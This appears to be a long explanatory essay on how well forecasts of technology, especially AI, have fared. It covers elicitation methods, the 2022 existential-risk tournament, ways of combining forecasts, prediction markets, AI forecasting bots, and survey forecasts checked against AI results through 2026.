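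Carlini's readers chose to take part and were not necessarily experts. But Meng, Way and colleagues compared energy specialists' forecasts with actual outcomes and found the same mistake.

The way people are asked for a range affects how overconfident they are. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges for facts such as historical dates, and found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. People did better when they estimated the low end and the high end in separate questions, probably because each question made them think of different reasons they might be wrong. They were still overconfident, and the questions were about facts rather than forecasts, but this is one of the few simple changes to a question that researchers have tested against true answers.

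### Asking for similar cases first

People asked about a new situation often think of one vivid comparison and reason from that. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more systematic way of using comparisons. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. The experts listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was, and said which of the possible outcomes each case had led to. An administrator, not the expert, then turned the answers into a forecast, usually by taking the outcome of the most similar case.

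These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts who simply predicted the outcome were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% they would have got by guessing. Experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest were right 60% of the time.

The gain from 32% to 46% is large, and it was measured against actual outcomes. The 60% is harder to interpret, because people with several relevant cases in mind probably already knew more about such conflicts, and filling in a form does not give a forecaster direct experience.

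All eight conflicts ended in one of a few known ways, and disputes over pay and takeovers are common. An unprecedented technology has only distant cases, like Davidson's loose reference classes for AGI, and an administrator would have had to decide which of those most resembled AGI to combine them. The method should work better on the parts of a forecast that have precedents, such as how long regulators take to approve a new kind of medicine.

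### Tournaments with rules fixed in advance

A forecasting tournament gives everyone the same questions, asks for numerical forecasts, and states beforehand how the organisers will settle each question. This removes most of the problems that made old forecasts hard for Muehlhauser to grade. For example, the forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1975 might become the question "Will the national weather service's forecast of the next day's high temperature be within three degrees on at least 80% of days in 1975?" Anyone with the records could have answered that in January 1976.

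AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey built this way. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. One was the best score on the seven original tasks of RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on open-ended machine-learning problems. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so AI Digest could also compare forecasts made before and after the announcement.

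Forecasters who made specific predictions could learn from their mistakes within about a year. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions in December 2024 and later checked them against the results. The predictions were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue, the reverse of what people who think AI is overhyped might expect. A vague prediction that "AI will make rapid progress in 2025" would have counted as correct without revealing either error.

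Clear rules do not make a forecast more accurate. Tetlock's forecasters were far better calibrated than Kahn and Wiener, but they were different people answering questions about different subjects, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues gave randomly chosen participants less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from a base rate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that the training improved accuracy by 6–11% in each of four years. The questions were about world politics, and most were settled within a year.

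Tournaments are largely unsuited to long-range forecasts of technology. A question about 2060 can't be scored in time for forecasters to learn from the result, and those who never expect to see a result have little reason to be careful. The 2022 tournament partly worked around this by rewarding forecasters for predicting what another group would say. This encourages care, but it also rewards errors when both groups share a mistaken assumption, as the GeneSweep bettors did about human genes.

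Rules that anyone can apply also push organisers towards things that are easy to measure. A question about a benchmark score has a clear answer, but people will argue over whether "machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people" even when it is nearly true. Someone can forecast RE-Bench scores perfectly and still be wrong about how soon AI will change the economy. A tournament can also ask only about things the organisers have thought of. Gordon and Helmer saw the same weakness in their own study, which could narrow down the dates of expected developments but not uncover surprises.

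A planner forecasting a new technology can use several practices that have done better than an alternative when researchers checked the answers: collecting separate answers before any discussion, feeding them back anonymously, asking for the two ends of a range separately, listing similar cases first, and giving a short course in base rates. These practices were tested on known facts or mostly near-term events, so they may not improve a forecast for 2060. There is weaker evidence that numerical probabilities and fixed resolution rules improve accuracy, but without them nobody in 2060 will be able to tell whether the forecast was accurate.

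## Which forecasters did better, and how best to combine them

Older forecasts offer planners little help in choosing whom to ask, because specialists and generalists seldom answered the same questions. Wise found that expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy in forecasts from 1890 to 1940. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The best comparison for technology is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and generalists with proven forecasting records answered the same questions under rules fixed in advance.

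### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that settled within about a year. The other 80 were specialists: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in threats to humanity generally. From June to October 2022 they forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and finally in mixed teams.

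Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good early indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the specialists in the last row are AI specialists.

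| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

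Some participants gave more practical reasons. In comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's 2023 summary, one recalled that feedback from team-mates often took more than a week, and the details had faded by then. Another wrote that everyone had been working for months before superforecasters and specialists could talk to each other. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

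About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a grave danger, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from who signed up rather than from what specialists know.

### The questions that had settled by 2025

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. Four asked about AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI did much better than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned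 to the result that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating these as yes-or-no forecasts gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists, while saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25. This makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because anyone who spreads probability over many possible test scores will put little on the extremes, and an extreme score will sometimes occur. Participants made their last forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The four results were also closely connected, because they all depended on how fast AI systems improved. The errors were therefore closer to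 one large mistake than to four separate ones, though all four were in the same direction.

Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the specialists' was 600,000, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

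Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. But over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th person in a ranking of 100, and could easily be due to chance. A planner interested only in AI would have done better to ask the specialists, though nobody could have known that in 2022.

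Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored on average 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

Individual participants did no better than a forecast of "no change" or an extended trend, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The "no change" forecast must have failed on the AI tests, where scores rose sharply, so its good result came from the other questions. The 38 questions are a fair test of forecasting two or three years ahead, but only a handful concerned technologies that might change abruptly.

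The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which would put it ahead of about 84 out of 100 participants. There was weak evidence that the median also beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that scores on the early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but they did not, because the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

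This result doesn't rule out a link between skill and long-run forecasts, because thirty-eight questions, several of them closely related, measure anyone's ability only roughly. But it does mean that neither side can use the 2025 scores to settle the argument about AI risk.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Favouring them would therefore lower the estimated risk of extinction, while favouring those with the best short-run accuracy would leave it roughly the same. It is hard to say whether skill at predicting other people's views is a sign of good judgment about the future or only of holding a typical opinion.

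The public's estimates of extinction risk depended so heavily on how the question was asked that combining them would make little sense. When the institute asked for percentages, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" and showed examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. Nobody has run the same test on specialists or superforecasters, who may be less easily swayed.

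### Four ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance that a new technology will arrive by 2040 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. There are several ways to combine these into one forecast.

The mean adds them up and divides by five, which gives 21.2%. The median takes the middle answer, 10%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9 and 60% becomes 3/2. It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

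(1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.131

Converting back, 0.131/1.131 is about 11.6%.

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to very confident forecasts than the arithmetic mean does. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This extra weight is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, and a weakness if they were overconfident, as many forecasters of technology have been.

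A fourth method, extremising, pushes the combined forecast further towards 0 or 1. Five engineers might each know a different reason to doubt that a device will work, and each put its chances at 20%. Someone who knew all five reasons would give it less than 20%, so the engineers' average forecast is too high. But if all five had got their doubts from the same article, their agreement would add no information, and pushing the forecast down would be a mistake.

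The usual way to extremise is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) estimated the power that would have corrected prices on two prediction markets, where people bet on events and a contract's price serves as a probability. On one of the markets, the average power for prices more than a month before the event was 1.32, which means a price of 70% corresponds to a true chance of about 75%. Le also cites Baron and colleagues, who found that extremising improved the calibration of forecasts in a large tournament.

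Raising the odds of each of the five forecasts to the power of 1.32 lowers the combined forecast from 11.6% to 6.4%. The table gives each method's Brier penalty if the technology arrives and if it does not.

| Method | Combined forecast | Penalty if it does not arrive | Penalty if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.2% | 0.045 | 0.621 |
| Median | 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.6% | 0.013 | 0.782 |
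| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 6.4% | 0.004 | 0.877 |
| Average penalty of the five people | | 0.093 | 0.669 |

Extremising helps slightly if nothing happens and hurts badly if the surprise occurs. One surprise worsens the score by as much as extremising improves it over ten questions where nothing happens, so extremising helps on average only if technologies with forecasts like these arrive less than about 9% of the time. The median beats the mean if they arrive less than about 16% of the time. A planner who chooses one of these methods is partly assuming how often surprises happen, and an unprecedented technology has no base rate to support that assumption.

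The table also shows why averaging helps. The mean forecast's penalty always equals the individuals' average penalty minus the variance of their forecasts, a measure of how far apart they are. The variance here is 0.048, so the mean's penalty is 0.048 lower than the individuals' average whether or not the technology arrives. The other methods have no such guarantee, and if the technology arrives they all do worse than the average person in the group. The mean is guaranteed to beat only the average member, and it cannot cancel a mistake that everyone shares, as the GeneSweep bets showed.

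### Giving more weight to people with a good record

A group can also give some people's forecasts more weight than others'. If the person who said 60% gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the average rises from 21% to 36%. If the person who said 1% gets half the weight instead, it falls to 14%. So a small difference in how the group judges the forecasters can matter more than the choice between mean and median.

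The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a systematic way to set the weights. Analysts ask each expert questions from the expert's own field whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not. The experts answer with ranges, and the analysts score them on how often the ranges contain the truth and how narrow they are. An expert who scores well on both gets a large weight on the question the analysts want answered, while a poorly calibrated one may get none. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 professional studies by setting aside some of the questions with known answers. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33.

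That is good evidence for the method when the test questions resemble the real one. For a new technology, it is unclear what the test questions should be. Analysts could have used the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament to weight its forecasts of extinction, but accuracy on those questions was unrelated to views about 2100, so the weighted forecast would have been close to the unweighted one.

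Choosing forecasters by their record works much better on short-run questions, where the next question resembles the last. In summer 2026, Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs, or "bots", with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Adding the other bots made the combined forecast worse because most of them were poor forecasters.

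### How the choice of method changes AI timelines

In AI Impacts' surveys, most of the questions are still open, so outcomes cannot show which method is best. But Adamczewski found that the methods give very different pictures of what AI researchers think. These are the chances that respondents in the 2023 survey gave when the question named a fixed number of years:

| What machines could do | Within | Mean answer | Median answer |
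|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| Every task | 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| Every task | 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| Every occupation | 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| Every occupation | 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| Every occupation | 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The mean and median are fairly close for tasks but far apart for occupations, where most people gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones.

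Averaging the dates that people gave doesn't work. When the survey asked in how many years there would be a 10% chance of machines being able to do every occupation, the median answer was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The geometric mean of odds also fails, because it multiplies the odds together and a forecast of 0% has odds of zero. A single such answer can make the combined forecast 0%, whatever everyone else said. Many respondents did say 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depended heavily on how mild the replacements were.

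Adamczewski preferred the median of the respondents' curves to the mean that Grace and colleagues had used. The two methods diverge for distant dates because some respondents put the chance near zero for centuries. If a quarter of the group does so, the mean cannot rise much above 75%, however sure the others are. The median does not depend on how low the minority's estimates are. Using Grace and colleagues' method, Adamczewski calculates that the chance of machines being able to do every occupation reaches 80% only in 2843.

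Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations. The median of the combined answers gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published method gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for tasks alone. The difference comes partly from including the occupation answers and partly from using the median. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities or the years.

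The choice of curve matters much less. Grace and colleagues used a type of curve that usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers, and some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

A combined forecast also does not show how much the researchers disagree. For the chance of full automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

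### A million market forecasts

A prediction market combines forecasts without anyone choosing a formula. People who think a contract is too cheap buy it, which raises the price, and those who bet more money have more influence. *The knowability of the future* (2026) examined about a million settled contracts from four markets, in twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. The prices were very well calibrated, even early in a contract's life.

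This is strong evidence that markets can forecast familiar events, but probably few of the contracts were about anything new. Le sorted 210,608 contracts from the American exchange Kalshi into six subjects, none of which was technology. About 36% were about cryptocurrency prices, 26% about sports, 18% about finance, 13% about the weather, and 3% each about entertainment and politics. On Polymarket, the other market that Le studied, 42.5% of the contracts fell into a miscellaneous group that included technology launches, celebrity events and internet jokes. Even a technology launch has many precedents when an established company is launching a product.

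An average over many forecasts can hide poor forecasts of new technology. Suppose that 1% of the contracts priced at 10% concerned new technologies, and that 40% of those came true, while the rest came true 10% of the time. Overall, 10.3% of the contracts priced at 10% would have come true, and the market would still look almost perfectly calibrated.

Le found that the errors in market prices vary by subject. Between a week and a month before the event, political contracts priced at 70 cents on Kalshi had about an 82% chance of paying out, so prices were too cautious. Weather contracts priced at 70 cents in their final hour had only about a 64% chance, so prices were too confident. A forecaster who wanted to correct market prices by extremising would therefore need a different power for each subject, and an unprecedented technology has no settled contracts from which to estimate one.

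### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become good enough to consider alongside human forecasters. The main comparison is ForecastBench. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it with 1,000 questions for language models, members of the public and superforecasters. Some questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

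In July 2026 several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and uses one model to combine the forecasts of several others. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute cautions that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

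Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same months. The best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the spring of 2025. In early 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes as too small to be significant. By the summer it was 0.26 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

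Parity on these questions may mean less than it appears to. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's market questions include some that anyone could answer from records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells forecasts by humans, but the examples support its objection. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market price that the benchmark shows them. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than that price, and that none, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it. Copying the price is a baseline like "no change", and neither humans nor machines have yet clearly shown more skill than that on these questions.

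The tests also provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. All 297 questions in Metaculus's early 2026 contest settled between January and May of that year. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Planners often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a technology is to arrive if a government doubles its research budget.

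AI systems seem to underestimate AI progress, as people did in the 2022 tournament. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November.

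## Forecasts of artificial intelligence, 1950 to 2026

In the first decades of AI research, the field's founders were too optimistic, and several things they promised within ten years took almost forty. The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 underestimated AI's abilities.

### Turing, Simon and Newell

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about 50 years, computers with a memory of around a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes of questioning. This forecast is easier to grade than most because Turing gave a date, a time limit and a success threshold.

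Turing correctly forecast that computers would have about a billion binary digits of memory by 2000. That is about 125 megabytes, roughly what a home computer had that year. But judges at a contest in 2000 still picked out the machines about nine times in ten. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges, helped by a supposed age and nationality that excused odd answers. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a character. Turing's date for machines passing as human was therefore 14 to 25 years too early, depending on how strict one is.

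Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made four forecasts in 1958 for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
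| A computer will write music that critics find beautiful | In 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This has not happened |

The first three came true in some form, about three decades late. Simon went further in 1965, writing that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

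In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed. The 95 were not a random sample, and the people who made them meant different things by human-level AI. But the review gives no reason to prefer an expert's date to anyone else's, which matches what Wise found for predictions from 1890 to 1940. Some of the predictions may still prove correct, since people who repeatedly predict human-level AI in 20 years will eventually be right.

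### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Surveys improved on such collections by putting the same question to many people at once. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040. The mean date was 2081 because some respondents chose dates many centuries away. It is too early to judge either date.

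Nearer milestones make a better test of forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. The survey covered 32 tasks, with at least 24 answers for each. As in the later surveys, half of the respondents named years and half gave probabilities for fixed years, so the table gives two dates for an even chance of each milestone. The first combines both halves, and the second is the median for those who named years.

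| Task | Both halves | Those who named years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2026 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at high school | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2026 | About 2025, on a lenient reading |
| Beat the best Go players after practising no more games than they have | 2034 | 2025 | No known case |
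| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2026 for the proofs, though people still chose many of the problems |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |

The forecasts for code, essays and songs were good, missing by about five years at most. The song forecast is hard to grade because nobody can observe whether a song is "good enough". In late 2025 an AI-generated song topped a Billboard chart of country downloads, and 97% of people in a survey by the streaming company Deezer could not tell AI music from human music, but neither is equivalent to reaching the Top 40. The Go question was harder than it sounds because it required AI to win with a similar amount of practice to a human player. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten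 the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey, but it had probably played about 100 million practice games, while Lee had probably played about 50,000.

The two mathematics forecasts were decades too late, and the laundry forecast was too early. Essays arrived three years earlier than forecast by the date in one column and on time by the date in the other.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, published by the think tank Rethink Priorities in February 2023, graded all 32 forecasts. It counted 10 tasks as having become feasible, while the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it all 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling the dates among the tasks at random gave a score of 0.31, so the researchers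 had some idea of which tasks would come first.

A score of 0.21 is respectable, but it is about what someone would get by giving every task a 31% chance, knowing in advance that 10 of the 32 would be achieved. The method was also somewhat unfair to the researchers, because it rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Readers disputed several of the grades. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for instance, could beat 99.8% of players of the video game StarCraft II, but not the very best. One reader argued that the Bing chatbot could already write a good essay. The grader ruled that the chatbot had come out too late to count, but calculated that including it would have worsened the score to 0.24.

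The same discussion criticizes the 2022 follow-up survey more harshly. Respondents predicted that AI would take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had clearly reached already. Some of the error in these surveys therefore came from misjudging what AI could already do, because the field was moving too fast for even its researchers to keep up with work outside their own area.

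Forecasts also varied widely with where researchers had studied. In the 2016 survey, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected this to take 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts had rested mainly on knowledge of AI, experience should have made more difference than place of study.

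The researchers revised their dates unevenly. Grace and colleagues found that the expected date for machines to do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Yet the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 11 of them moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported that respondents to a 2019 survey expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2049 in the published results of the 2016 survey.

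### Mathematics in 2026

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI could solve one of a list of famous unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast was an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, and Todd reports that the median answer from more than 1,000 of them was about 2054.

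On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at the company: "We didn't expect it to solve any." As many as 10,000 copies of the system worked at once, for about 88 hours in all. A week later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time, along with a computer-checked version. Mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years.

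The result came 28 years before the researchers' median date. OpenAI had given its system a list of problems, almost exactly as the question described. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that the company began only after hearing about work that he and Levent Alpöge had done on closely related problems, using OpenAI's tools among others. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its AI agents had seen that work before it became public, although it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped to improve its models. The dispute affects judgments of how far the system worked without human help, but it does not make a forecast of a date in the 2050s more accurate.

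On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Because a mathematician took part throughout, this case fits the survey question less well than OpenAI's.

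A researcher whose median date was 2054 could still have allowed a chance of a few per cent by 2026. Forecasters who gave probabilities for nearer dates can be judged more directly, and they did not do much better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a forecasting panel known as LEAP, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

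### Benchmarks one or two years ahead

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests. On MATH, the set of school competition problems, they expected about 13% by June 2022 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. The best score by June 2022 was 50%. On MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best system got 68%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate tampering. Their largest error by far was the underestimate on MATH.

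The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 did better. These were the results for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI graded them:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
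| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was seven points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on the benchmark, while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The RE-Bench result is approximate because it covers five of the seven tasks.

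These forecasters were unusual in that most who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run beliefs to trust.

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some from LEAP and his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

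| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd said 32%, more than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) by the end of 2026 | Todd said 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
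| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and refer to the time that a skilled person would need.

Todd's ranking of the groups is plausible but less firm than a tournament result, because he compared forecasts with outcomes on a handful of questions and did not score each group over the whole panel. The questions were also closely related, so in a period of fast progress the group that expected the most progress was bound to come out ahead, as the specialists did on AI in the 2022 tournament.

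### Why the forecasts of capability ran low

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. The first is extending percentage scores in a straight line. People tend to read a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it is better understood as a doubling. Suppose a system's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 16% after another three years. But if the odds of solving a problem double every six months, they rise 64-fold over those three years, from 4:96 to about 2.7 to 1, which is a score of 73%. Under the same rule, gains slow near the top, because another doubling of the odds raises the score only from 73% to 84%. SWE-Bench Verified, the one benchmark that AI Digest's forecasters overestimated, already had a score of 72% after o3.

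Todd's second mistake was about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or fall back to the earlier rate. He often put his forecast halfway between the two, which is a reasonable way to limit the error but makes the forecast sure to be wrong. A forecaster who thinks a score is equally likely to be 30% or 90% minimises the expected squared error by saying 60%, and then misses by 30 points either way. Advice to "extend the trend" would not have helped, because the dispute was over how much of the past to include, as it was for the cost of launching rockets.

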